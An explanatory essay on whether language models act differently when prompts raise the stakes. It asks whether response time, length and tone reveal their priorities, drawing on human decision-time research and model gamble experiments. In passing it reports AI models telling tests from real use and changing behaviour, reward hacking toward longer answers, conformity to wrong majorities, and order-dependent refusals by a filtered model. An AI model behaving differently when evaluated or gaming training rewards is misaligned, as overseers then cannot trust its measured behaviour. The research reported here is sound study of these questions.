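# Do language models behave differently when more is at stake, and can speed, length and tone reveal their priorities?

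## What stakes, surface signals and priorities mean for a language model

Large language models are computer programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use them for both school quizzes and medical questions, and researchers have begun to measure whether a model's answers change when a request describes more serious consequences. This matters in practice because a model that made more mistakes on serious tasks would be dangerous in a hospital. Researchers also hope such changes will reveal which consideration governs a model's behaviour when two conflict, such as a user's wishes and a patient's safety.

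Suppose a user asks a model whether a certain dose of a drug is safe for an adult. In one version of the request, the user adds that the question comes from a pharmacy quiz; in the other, that a nurse is about to give the dose to a patient. The second answer takes four seconds longer, is twice as long and gravely warns the user to confirm with a pharmacist. Time taken, length and tone are *surface signals*, features of a response that anyone can measure without judging its content. The changes could mean that the patient's safety governs the second answer, but they could also arise because the second prompt contains different words and resembles a different kind of document. The second answer might also be worse than the first, despite being longer.

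Published comparisons have the same problem. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) started from 1,000 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and had a model retell each case in a patient's voice, with a second check that every original fact survived. Clinical models were less accurate on the retold cases. But the retellings were also longer, averaging 261 words in a voice marked by money worries and 301 in one marked by family and tradition, compared with 137 for the originals, so the loss can't be attributed to the presence of a patient. The wording changed too, and *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) found that the framing of a patient's question shifted medical answers even when the models received the same evidence. Length and wording are *confounds* here, which are factors that change along with the one under study and could explain the result by themselves.

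### Three senses of stakes

*Stakes* are the good or harm that a prompt ties to a task, whether or not the answer has real consequences. In the simplest experiments, stakes are only a number. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The researchers multiplied the four penalties (0, 2, 6 and 10) by the same factor λ, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. Because λ is positive, this scaling doesn't change which choice is best, so theory predicts no change in play, at least for a player whose choices depend only on the penalties. But cooperation shifted substantially, often in opposite directions in different models. This makes it hard to interpret the shifts as one shared response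 to importance.

The nurse's request belongs to a second kind, where the prompt describes a consequence. *ContextAdapt* (2026), for example, compares low-stakes and high-stakes versions of professional scenarios. A description gives the model far more information than a multiplied number does, because it includes people, duties and a profession with its own way of writing. This makes the prompt closer to situations people care about, but it also makes it harder to change the stakes without changing something else.

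Third, a model may treat a consequence as real. It can also answer a prompt about a dying patient as if it were an exam question. The only way to tell is from behaviour, by checking whether its answers change when the prompt carries signs of being an exercise. The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by AAP, reports that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Whether the consequence is real is a separate question, because a model connected to a hospital's ordering software could do harm in response to text that looks exactly like a training exercise.

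### Stakes without anything to lose

In these cases, the student may lose a mark or the patient may die, but the model need not be affected. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) starts from the point that language models do not metabolise and "have no stake in their own continuation". It instead proposes a behavioural criterion, under which an agent has a stake in something if harming or threatening that thing changes what the agent does.

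On their account, such stakes can come from a model's context or from its training. Context-level stakes, such as those set by a table of payoffs, last only while the relevant text is in the context. *Emulated* stakes come from training and persist across conversations. Human writing often describes people taking care when lives depend on them, and a model trained to continue such writing may reproduce that care. The nurse's prompt involves both kinds, since it mentions a patient but how much a patient matters to the model depends on its training.

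Zhu and colleagues tested whether language models conform to a majority. They asked models factual questions that the models could answer correctly alone, but first showed them a transcript in which every other participant gave the same wrong answer. The models often switched to the majority's answer, although the prompt offered no reward for agreeing and the other participants were only text and could not react. The effect shrank in models with further training as assistants (sharply in two model families, slightly in two others), which suggests that it came from the human writing the models first learned from. Bito and colleagues later found that models conformed more when their votes were named rather than secret, or when the vote would count in a performance review.

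Masumori and Ikegami told simulated agents that running out of energy meant death. Several models then abandoned tasks that required crossing a lethal zone, and compliance fell to 33 per cent. Anagnou and Salge consider this weaker evidence than the conformity results. They think death has bad associations in the training text, so models that predict text favour actions that avoid it.

The behavioural criterion can make explanations circular. If any change in behaviour is enough to establish a stake, the longer answer to the nurse establishes a stake in the patient's safety, and that stake cannot then explain the longer answer. Anagnou and Salge guard against this in part by insisting on actions. They argue that if an agent apologises and promises to do better but does exactly what it did before, the sanction is not acting on a stake. This complicates the study of surface signals, because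 tone can change while the action stays the same. Anagnou and Salge also warn that emulated stakes need not fit the situation, so a model may conform where it has nothing to gain.

### How a model produces an answer

The mechanics explain why length, time and tone tend to move together. A model works in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

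P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The loop ends when the software draws a marker that closes the answer. An answer is long when that marker stays improbable for many steps, and each step takes time. *Wall-clock latency*, the seconds between sending a request and receiving the answer, therefore depends largely on the number of tokens, but also on the hardware and how busy the servers are. The probability of every token depends on the prompt, so adding one word such as "patient" can change the vocabulary, length and delay at once, and these changes shouldn't be counted as three independent pieces of evidence.

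Many current models also write *reasoning tokens* before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a riddle about something dark in the morning that sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, hides these tokens from users but counts and bills for them, and says they usually number from a few hundred to tens of thousands. A sample record in an earlier edition of its guide, *Reasoning models*, lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning, leaving at most 162 for the visible answer. The length of the visible answer is called *verbosity*, and it can stay the same even when the model does much more work.

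The amount of reasoning depends on more than stakes. OpenAI's models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, and developers can set the effort level, from "none" to "max" depending on the model. If the nurse's version of the question is also harder, the extra reasoning may reflect the difficulty. Extra reasoning therefore can't safely be equated with what psychologists call response caution, which is how much evidence a person gathers before committing to an answer.

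A language model acquires its habits in training. In *pre-training*, it learns to predict what comes next in a large body of text. Developers then use *post-training* to turn it into an assistant, partly by rewarding the responses that human raters or other models prefer. These rewards can favour features that nobody meant to encourage, and length is the best-studied case. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that raters prefer longer responses, that models therefore learn to write them, and that length accounts for much of the measured gain from this kind of training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against checklists of desirable content, and answers on a health benchmark grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters during training. Longer answers tended to satisfy more checklist items, although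 the paper does not claim that the checklists caused the growth. A model trained this way might write the nurse a long answer because long medical answers scored well in training.

A model's tone may come from the human text it learned to imitate. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a model expresses distress or panic because it predicts that a human in the Assistant's position would. The three researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, know of no part of their own post-training that directly encourages such wording, but they are unsure how complete their account is. If it is roughly right, we should expect a model trained on human text to answer gravely about a patient, whatever its priorities.

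### What counts as a dominant priority

A model's *dominant priority* is the consideration that decides its behaviour when two considerations conflict. The definition describes what the model does and assumes no feelings. If a nurse asks for a dose that is easy to state, the correct answer is helpful, accurate and safe for the patient, so the reply cannot show which consideration is dominant. If the nurse asks for a bare yes or no when the safe answer depends on the patient's kidneys, following the request conflicts with accuracy and safety, and the reply can show which the model puts first.

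Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, also argue that a value priority is a relative ordering that becomes observable only in a forced trade-off. They therefore wrote 36 scenarios around twelve pairs of opposed values from a well-known psychological theory. One scenario, a government plan for total surveillance to prevent terrorism, sets security against self-direction. Ten models first answered an abstract questionnaire and then faced the conflicts. Benevolence and tradition ranked higher in the conflicts than in the questionnaire for all ten models, and conformity ranked lower for nine, so the questionnaire answers were a poor guide to what the models chose.

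In the same experiment's high-stakes condition, researchers told the models that delay would bring systemic failure, ruled out compromise and demanded an immediate choice. Security rose and pleasure fell in all ten models. These shifts can't be attributed to the stakes alone, because the prompt also changed the deadline and the permitted form of the answer, and systemic failure is itself a security concern. When the researchers asked models to argue for one side or the other, the scores followed the request in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Zhang and colleagues call their account strictly behavioural. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) draws the compatible conclusion from the wider literature that models express structured priorities, but that these depend on how researchers elicit them, so any claim about a dominant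 priority should specify the setting.

### From a changed signal to a priority

The inference under test is that a change in a surface signal when the stakes change reveals a priority. The experimenter controls the stakes and measures the signal, but has to infer the priority. This is *reverse inference*, reasoning from a signal back to a cause when other causes produce the same signal.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, show that the length and quality of a model's writing can fail to reveal its priorities. They asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a pretend competition whose winner would secure funding for some outcome. In one comparison the outcome stayed fixed, but half the prompts also stressed that the competition was important and that the model needed to do well. A panel of models that could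 not see the prompts favoured the writing from those prompts in 76.8 per cent of decided cases, and the incident reports were about 66 words longer. In another comparison the researchers removed this exhortation and varied the outcome, using each model's own consistent choices to find outcomes it ranked high or low. Writing for the high-ranked outcomes won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and no measured feature of the text changed reliably. The outcome did have some effect when it was plainly harmful, as the models then wrote worse than when the prompt named no outcome.

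A little probability shows what the third step needs. Let H be the hypothesis that the patient's safety governs the answer, R a rival such as a trained habit of writing long medical replies, and *s* the longer answer. Then

P(H | *s*) / P(R | *s*) = [P(*s* | H) / P(*s* | R)] × [P(H) / P(R)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that H and R are the only possible hypotheses and are equally likely at the start. The model would give a longer answer 90 per cent of the time if H were true and 80 per cent of the time if R were true. Seeing a longer answer would then raise the probability of H from 50 per cent to about 53 per cent. If a better design reduced the chance of a longer answer under R to 10 per cent, the same observation would raise the probability of H to 90 per cent.

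For the drug question, a better design might give the quiz version an equally long, equally medical sentence that mentions a patient but lets nothing depend on the answer. It would keep the effort setting and the difficulty the same. It would also include the nurse who wants a bare yes or no, so that the model has to choose, as formal tests of motive try to ensure. An experimenter could then check whether the long, slow or grave answers are the ones that withhold the unsafe "yes".

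## What response times can show about preferences in people

The hope that a delay can reveal a priority comes from research on people. Psychologists have known at least since 1937, when Dashiell studied favourite colours, that people choose more slowly between two things they like about equally. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites the same pattern in choices between gambles and in choices between money now and money later. It also notes that the pattern looks odd to an economist, because people take longest to choose when the options are almost equally good and picking the worse one makes little difference. The likely reason is that small differences in value take longer to detect.

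If language models resembled people choosing between colours, the four extra seconds spent on the nurse's question about a dose would suggest that the model was close to indifferent between two possible answers, rather than that the patient's safety mattered a great deal to it. But people can also take longer because they are being careful, and the main theory of decision times treats indifference and care as separate quantities.

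### The drift diffusion model

In the *drift diffusion model*, a person choosing between two options collects noisy evidence and keeps a running total of how much it favors one over the other. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares this to a tug-of-war. Zhang (2012), in *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making*, gives the example of a driver who approaches a traffic light in fog and needs longer than usual to tell red from green. Each glimpse adds a little evidence, some of it misleading, and the driver acts once the total favors one color strongly enough.

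In symbols, the total *x* starts at zero and changes over each short interval d*t* by

d*x* = *v* d*t* + σ d*W*

The *drift rate* *v* is the average evidence gained per unit of time, σ is the amount of noise, and d*W* is a random step. The person picks the favoured option if *x* reaches +*a* first, and the other option if it reaches −*a* first. In a choice between drinks, *v* measures how strongly the person prefers one of them, while in a question with a right answer it measures how clearly the evidence points to that answer. The boundary *a* measures the person's response caution. Measured response times also include time not spent weighing the options, such as time spent reading them and pressing a key.

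Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (2006), set out what follows for speed and accuracy:

mean decision time = (*a*/*v*) · tanh(*av*/σ²)

P(favoured option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*av*/σ²))

The function tanh climbs from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. A stronger preference makes choices both faster and more consistent. More caution makes them slower but also more consistent. With σ set to 1, four combinations give these results:

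| State | *v* | *a* | Mean decision time | Favoured option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak preference, low caution | 0.2 | 1 | 0.99 | 60% |
| Weak preference, high caution | 0.2 | 2 | 3.80 | 69% |
| Strong preference, low caution | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98.2% |
| Strong preference, high caution | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 99.97% |

A careless person with hardly any preference takes 0.99 units of time to choose, and a careful person with a strong preference takes 1.00. These times are too close to tell the two people apart, although the first chooses the favoured option only 60 per cent of the time and the second chooses it almost every time.

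Combining the choices with the decision times therefore gives both *a* and *v*. If P is the share of choices that go to the favoured option, then tanh(*av*/σ²) equals 2P − 1, so dividing the mean decision time by 2P − 1 gives the ratio *a*/*v*. The ratio is 5 for the careless person and 1 for the careful one. The odds of the choice give the product *av*, and *a* and *v* can be calculated from the ratio and the product. This requires many repetitions of the same choice, though, and a way to subtract the time spent reading and pressing keys.

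Stakes most naturally affect the boundary, *a*. Suppose each error carries a penalty of K and each unit of time a penalty of 1. With *v* and σ both equal to 1, the boundary with the lowest expected total penalty satisfies K = 2*a* + sinh(2*a*), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The best boundary is 1 when the penalty for an error is 5.6, and 2 when it is 31.3. Raising the boundary from 1 to 2 increases the mean decision time from 0.76 to 1.93 and accuracy from 88 to 98 per cent, while the strength of the evidence stays the same. An ideal decision-maker would thus slow down as the penalty for errors rose, without any change in what it preferred. It takes experiments to find out how closely people follow this rule when payoffs grow.

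The same ambiguity can mislead experimenters who aren't studying stakes. Bogacz and colleagues warn that a change meant to make a task harder might alter response times by leading people to adopt a different boundary.

### What a delay adds to a choice

The strongest argument for inferring preferences from response times is that they can distinguish between people who make the same choice. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) imagine asking Anne and Bob whether they would rather have $25 today or $40 in two weeks. Both choose to wait, Anne after 5 seconds and Bob after 10. Anne's faster choice suggests that she found waiting more attractive and is therefore the more patient of the two.

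Konovalov and Krajbich tested this reasoning on choices about risk, delay and sharing money. In one experiment, all 61 participants first chose whether to accept a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50, and 44 declined. Because those 44 gave the same answer, it can't show which of them disliked losses more. But those who declined faster tended to show a stronger dislike of losses across all 30 of their choices, with a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was similar among the 17 who accepted the flip, but that group was too small to support a firm conclusion.

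Slow choices were also less stable. In two of the experiments, people answered the same questions twice. When choosing between money now and money later, they took a median of 1.36 seconds the first time on decisions they later reversed, compared with 1.17 seconds on those they repeated. For the gambles the gap was wider, at 2.36 seconds compared with 1.4. Both differences held after the researchers controlled for how close the options were in estimated value.

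The researchers also estimated preferences from response times alone. They took each person's slowest tenth of decisions, calculated the preference that would make the person indifferent between the options in each, and averaged the results. The correlations between these estimates and estimates from people's choices ranged from 0.44 to 0.71. The method uses only slow decisions because, in the diffusion model, very slow decisions rarely occur unless the person is nearly indifferent, while fast ones can occur at any strength of preference.

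That last step holds only if caution stays roughly constant. If Bob demands more evidence than Anne before answering any question, we can't infer much about his patience from his 10 seconds. Konovalov and Krajbich list stake size among the other influences on response time, and most of the decisions they studied took one to three seconds, so the results may not extend to slow and complicated ones. They also point out that different researchers could interpret a long delay as a sign that a person is very well informed or that the person has no evidence either way.

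Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ask whether noisy choices reveal a preference at all. In their worked example, a person whose appetite for risk varies from day to day chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a one-in-twenty chance of 20. The person takes the sure payment 60 per cent of the time, yet gets slightly more value from the lottery on average, because the lottery is much more attractive when they feel bold and only somewhat less attractive when they feel timid. An observer who went by the majority of choices would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the sure payment. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, in general, choice frequencies reveal nothing about average preference unless we assume something about the shape of the noise.

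Response times can replace that assumption. Let *p* be the probability of choosing option *x* over option *y*, and let F*ₓ*(*t*) and F*ᵧ*(*t*) be the shares of *x* choices and *y* choices made by time *t*. If

F*ᵧ*(*t*) ≤ [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · F*ₓ*(*t*) for every *t*,

then the person prefers *x* or is indifferent, provided that larger differences in value produce faster choices. In plain words, however early we stop the clock, at least as many choices must have gone to *x* as to *y*. The lottery example fails this test in both directions. The fastest choices all go to the lottery, but the sure payment wins overall, so the method correctly withholds a verdict.

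This condition is fairly robust to differences in caution because it compares fast and slow answers to the same question. At any given boundary, the simplest diffusion model gives both options the same distribution of response times, so the condition holds whenever a person picks the favoured option more than half the time. Comparisons between questions are more fragile. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that if a person chooses *z* slowly over *x* but quickly over *y*, we can sometimes infer that they prefer *x* to *y* without seeing them choose between the two. This assumes the same link between value and speed in both questions. If more were at stake in the choice between *z* and *x*, extra caution could slow that choice and invalidate the inference. An experiment that times a model on low-stakes and high-stakes prompts also compares different questions, so it is fragile in the same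 way.

### Whether fast choices show intuitive generosity

Researchers have also used response times to judge which choices come from intuition. Many psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak applied this idea to a public-goods game. Each of four players received 40 units of money and could keep them or contribute them to a common pot, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally among the four. Each contributed unit therefore returned half a unit to every player, including the contributor. People who decided faster contributed more, and the researchers concluded that human intuition favours cooperation.

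Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, object that fast choices aren't necessarily intuitive, even if intuitive choices are fast, because easy choices are fast too. In their imaginary study of whether people intuitively favour ale or bourbon, an experimenter who offers fine ales and cheap bourbons finds that people choose ale quickly. Another experimenter, who offers the same participants cheap ales and fine bourbons, finds that they choose bourbon quickly.

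To test whether this happens with generosity, Krajbich and colleagues repeated the public-goods game with 175 students and varied the amount that each contributed unit returned to every player. They then compared the contributions of the faster and slower halves of the group:

| Return to each player per unit | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
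| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Faster players gave less than slower players when contributing was expensive, and more when it was cheap. The middle row repeats the original game. In that repeat, the difference was in the opposite direction from the 2012 finding, but small enough to be chance. If response speed showed that generosity was intuitive, the faster half should have given more in all three versions. The results fit the simpler idea that people decide quickly when one option clearly appeals to them more.

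A second experiment shows how to correct for this. Twenty-five people made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money with a stranger. Their typical selfish choice took 2.8 seconds and their typical generous choice 3.1. They chose the selfish option 64 per cent of the time, so the questions included more easy selfish choices than easy generous ones. Krajbich and colleagues estimated how strongly each person preferred one option to the other in every question. They found no difference in speed between selfish and generous choices when the preferences were equally strong. Without this correction, the response times would have suggested that selfishness is the intuitive response.

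The researchers could also create a difference in response times by changing which questions they included. In a separate set of 216 choices between $25 now and a larger sum later, people took about as long to choose either option. When the researchers kept only the 140 questions in which taking the money now was relatively attractive, people chose the immediate money about a tenth of a second faster than they chose to wait. Someone who saw only the reduced set might have concluded that impatience is intuitive. A set of medical prompts could mislead in the same way, since quick safe answers might mean only that the safe answer was easy to find in most of the questions.

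The critique leaves open whether people lean towards generosity. Rand, Greene and Nowak also ran experiments that put people under time pressure or encouraged them to trust their intuition, and Krajbich and colleagues don't dispute those results. But they argue that such a lean wouldn't show that there are two kinds of thinking, because a single process of accumulating evidence can start closer to one boundary than the other. De Neys (2022) also criticises the wider theory, arguing in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that critical assumptions of the popular two-process models are poorly conceived, including where researchers use them to explain generosity and moral decisions.

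### The Implicit Association Test

The best-known use of response times to uncover hidden attitudes is the *Implicit Association Test*. In the race version, people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one part, White faces share a key with good words and Black faces share the other with bad words. In another part, the pairings are swapped. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, explain the underlying idea using the example of grannies and cookies. If a person often encounters two things together, thinking of one brings the other to mind, and sorting them with the same key should be easier.

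The test's score, D, is the difference between a person's average times in the two parts, divided by the standard deviation of all of that person's times. Among 3.3 million Americans who took the race test between 2007 and 2020, 65 per cent had scores indicating a meaningful association of White people with good. Only 29 per cent said they preferred White people to Black people, and scores correlated modestly with stated attitudes, at 0.30. Morehouse and Banaji regard this gap as a central result, because the test was meant to measure attitudes that people can't or won't report. For the same reason, researchers have adapted it for reasoning models, counting reasoning tokens instead of milliseconds.

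Some people are slow at everything, and a raw difference in milliseconds would make them look more biased. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for this. Cai, Sriram and colleagues, in *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, reanalysed earlier data and found that the D score removed the link between general speed and measured bias. The D score does not correct for someone slowing down on only one of the pairings.

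The diffusion model shows why that matters. Suppose two people each take 0.48 units of time when White faces share a key with good words, with *v* = 2 and *a* = 1. When the pairings swap, the first person finds the sorting much harder, so *v* falls to 0.2 and the time rises to 0.99. The second finds it just as easy but is afraid of looking prejudiced, so *a* rises to 2 and the time to 1.00. They slow down by almost the same amount and can be distinguished only by their accuracy, which falls from 98 to 60 per cent for the first person and rises to almost 100 for the second.

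In *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test*, LaFollette, Rubez and colleagues looked for this effect in data from 115,601 people and 39 topics. They used a related model in which evidence for each answer accumulates separately and the first total to reach its boundary determines the response. They fitted it to both times and errors, which let them estimate response caution separately from how easily people reached the correct answer. Caution explained significantly more of the variation in D scores than ease did alone. According to Chicago Booth's account of the study, *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?*, people were especially cautious on the pairings that clash with common associations, so their scores overstated their bias.

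An earlier conference poster, *Dissociating Effects of Automatic from Controlled Processing* (LaFollette and Rubez, 2023), reported that caution distorted the test more on socially sensitive topics. The published abstract gives no figures, but we would expect this result if people slow down when a mistake might embarrass them.

The researchers say that their study doesn't invalidate the test. Caution was the best predictor of the biases that people openly reported, so it may carry some information about their attitudes. But two people can get the same score for different reasons, which is a serious problem when an employer uses the score to judge one of them. Project Implicit, which offers the test online, advises against using it for diagnosis, but Chicago Booth reports that it still features in personnel evaluations and discussions about hiring.

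## Gambles and economic games with larger and smaller payoffs

Response times are an indirect measure of how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Economists have a more direct one, which is to find the price at which a person changes their mind, and it also works on a language model. Suppose a coin flip pays either $5 or $15. Its *expected value*, the average payment over many flips, is $10. An experimenter offers the model a sure sum instead of the flip and varies the sum. If the model takes the flip whenever the sure sum is below $9 and takes the sure sum whenever it is above $9, then $9 is the *certainty equivalent* of the flip. The model gives up $1 of expected value to avoid the uncertainty, and this tenth of the expected value is its *risk premium*. With E for the expected value and C for the certainty equivalent,

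risk premium = (E − C) / E

The premium is zero for someone who goes only by the expected value, positive for a cautious person and negative for someone who enjoys gambling. Because it is a share of the expected value, we can compare the premium on a $10 coin flip with the premium on a $10 million one. An experimenter can therefore raise the stakes by adding zeros to the payoffs and changing almost nothing else in the prompt.

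### Coin flips from $10 to $10 million

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had language models choose between a coin flip and a sure sum at different levels of stakes. Each flip paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which the prompt stated so that the models didn't have to work it out. At each level, the researchers offered 41 different sure sums and asked about each one 50 times.

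| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Sure sum worth as much as the $10 million flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | $7.6 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% | $8.5 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% | $9.2 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | about $10 million |
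| Qwen3 8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | about $10 million |

The four frontier models became more cautious as the sums grew, while the two smaller, open-weight models did not change their behavior. Someone who tested one of the frontier models with $1,000 before trusting it with their retirement savings would find it more cautious with the savings than it was in the test.

The same team's second experiment, which used coin flips worth between $4 and $200 on average, did not show the same division between frontier and smaller models. Llama 4 Maverick accepted about $3.40 in place of a flip for $8 or nothing, but only about $123 in place of a flip for $400 or nothing, so its premium rose from 15 to 38 per cent. The premium for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, rose from 31 to 68 per cent. GPT-5.6 and Gemini didn't change, and Qwen's answers were too erratic to calculate a figure. These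 flips had a wider spread than the earlier ones, but Llama also became more cautious with larger sums on narrow flips. The researchers concluded from Llama's written reasoning that it treated the decision-maker's attitude to risk as unspecified and filled in a default, which changed with the size of the sum. Whether a model counts as sensitive to stakes can therefore depend on which gambles it is offered.

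Growing caution need not mean that a model takes the larger gamble more seriously. Money is usually worth less to people the more of it they have, and this alone makes large gambles less attractive. Imagine someone with $100,000 in savings who values total wealth by its logarithm, a standard assumption under which every doubling of wealth is equally welcome. For a flip between half and one and a half times E, their certainty equivalent C satisfies

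log(100,000 + C) = ½ log(100,000 + 0.5E) + ½ log(100,000 + 1.5E)

This person's premium is practically zero at $10, 1 per cent at $10,000, 6 per cent at $100,000 and 13 per cent at $10 million. GPT-5.6's rise from 0 to 8 per cent is about what we would expect from a sensible person with some savings. Sonnet's 10 per cent at $10 is harder to justify, since hardly anyone with savings needs to pay a dollar to avoid a $5 swing. Its 24 per cent at $10 million is also too high for this formula, which gives a premium of at most 13.4 per cent at any level of savings. Mikaelson and colleagues didn't try to separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values additional money, and they didn't specify the player's savings in the prompt.

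People also become more cautious when gambles are larger. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury found this in 2002 in experiments that paid real money. The effect is weaker when the payments are imaginary. The models had nothing to win, so they are better compared with people answering hypothetical questions.

### Tokens, beneficiaries and realistic cases

Human writing is full of advice about money, which a model might repeat. To reduce this problem, the Rethink Priorities team also ran gambles over "tokens", an invented currency with no use outside the game (and no connection to the tokens of text that models process). They varied who would receive the tokens. The figures below are certainty equivalents for gambles worth ten tokens on average. The sure amounts rose one token at a time, so a model that chooses the gamble over a sure nine tokens but takes a sure ten scores 9.5, which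 counts as risk-neutral.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

These five models were all most cautious when choosing for a person. The other four (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3 8B) stayed between 9.46 and 9.64 whoever received the tokens. When the recipient was a person or another AI, the prompt asked the model to estimate what the recipient would want, so the extra caution may reflect a belief that people dislike risk rather than greater concern for them.

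The researchers then attached consequences to the tokens. For an AI, more tokens would mean either more processors or stronger steering of its later responses towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of the 42 comparisons with usable data, 20 showed a reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious. Opus became more cautious when processors or steering were at stake, for itself or for another AI, but didn't react when a person's tokens were worth money. Gemini reacted only to the person's money. Kimi took slightly more risk when money was added, and GPT-5.6 didn't react to any of these stakes.

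These differences may not show what each model cares about, because the researchers didn't try to convince the models that anyone would receive processors or money, and adding each consequence also changed the wording. Opus was already very cautious with a person's tokens before they had any value, which could be why adding money made no difference.

The third set of tests replaced abstract bets with thirteen realistic cases, six about human affairs and seven about AI systems. In one, the model manages a pension fund for schoolteachers and chooses between an investment that returns 5.5 per cent a year and one that returns either 12 or 2 per cent. GPT-5.6 and Gemini were strongly cautious in this case, although they chose by expected value almost everywhere else. Opus was strongly cautious in six of the thirteen cases, and most of all in one about its own independence. It could accept a rule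 that let it make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or gamble on a rule that would allow either 80 or 10. Opus often chose the 14, even though the gamble would allow 45 on average.

That is an enormous risk premium by the formula. But Opus wrote in one reply, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake", and an agent that doesn't want more independence loses nothing by refusing the gamble. Its choice would then reflect a priority for human oversight and would not measure its attitude to risk. Since a model's account of its reasons can be wrong, changing the offer would be a better test. If the sure option allowed 60 independent decisions in 100, a model that disliked risk should take it, while a model that wanted oversight should prefer the gamble, because it has an even chance of allowing only 10.

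A safety filter blocked so many answers from a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, that it could not be compared with the others. It refused every question about tokens for itself. On the case about independence, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1 per cent of the time when the sure option came first. Refusals that depend so heavily on the order of two sentences are hard to interpret as a response to the stakes.

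### Steady choices without a settled attitude

If a model has a real attitude to risk, it should give the same answer when only the wording changes. Rethink Priorities tested this with a gamble for 20 tokens or nothing. They rewrote the prompt in dozens of ways, for example in the style of a drill sergeant, a recipe or a noir novel. In other versions they added sentences such as "It is a Tuesday". They also changed the order of the options, the format of the answer, and whether the model saw all the guaranteed amounts together or one at a time.

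The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 varied by less than 0.2 tokens under every kind of change. Those of Opus 5 varied by 0.43 tokens when the answer format changed, 0.95 when the order changed and 1.46 when it saw the amounts separately. This makes Opus the least stable of the four, although the paper's text at one point calls it the most stable.

Some of the added sentences were about stakes. One said that the tokens mattered a great deal and that this was the round that counted, while another called it a throwaway round. GPT-5.6 and Grok gave the same certainty equivalent whichever sentence was added, and Gemini's answers matched to within a thousandth of a token. But this summary leaves out the 20% of prompts with the most unusual results, so it shows that most of the added sentences made no difference to these models, but not whether the ones about stakes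 did.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that this steadiness comes from arithmetic. OpenAI's full-size models valued the 20-token gamble more highly with successive generations, from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which is as neutral as the test can measure. The models also became steadier. A model that calculates the expected value and picks the larger number will be both neutral and steady, because the calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. In support of this, the older models were closer to neutral when they saw the options side by side or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make the calculation easier.

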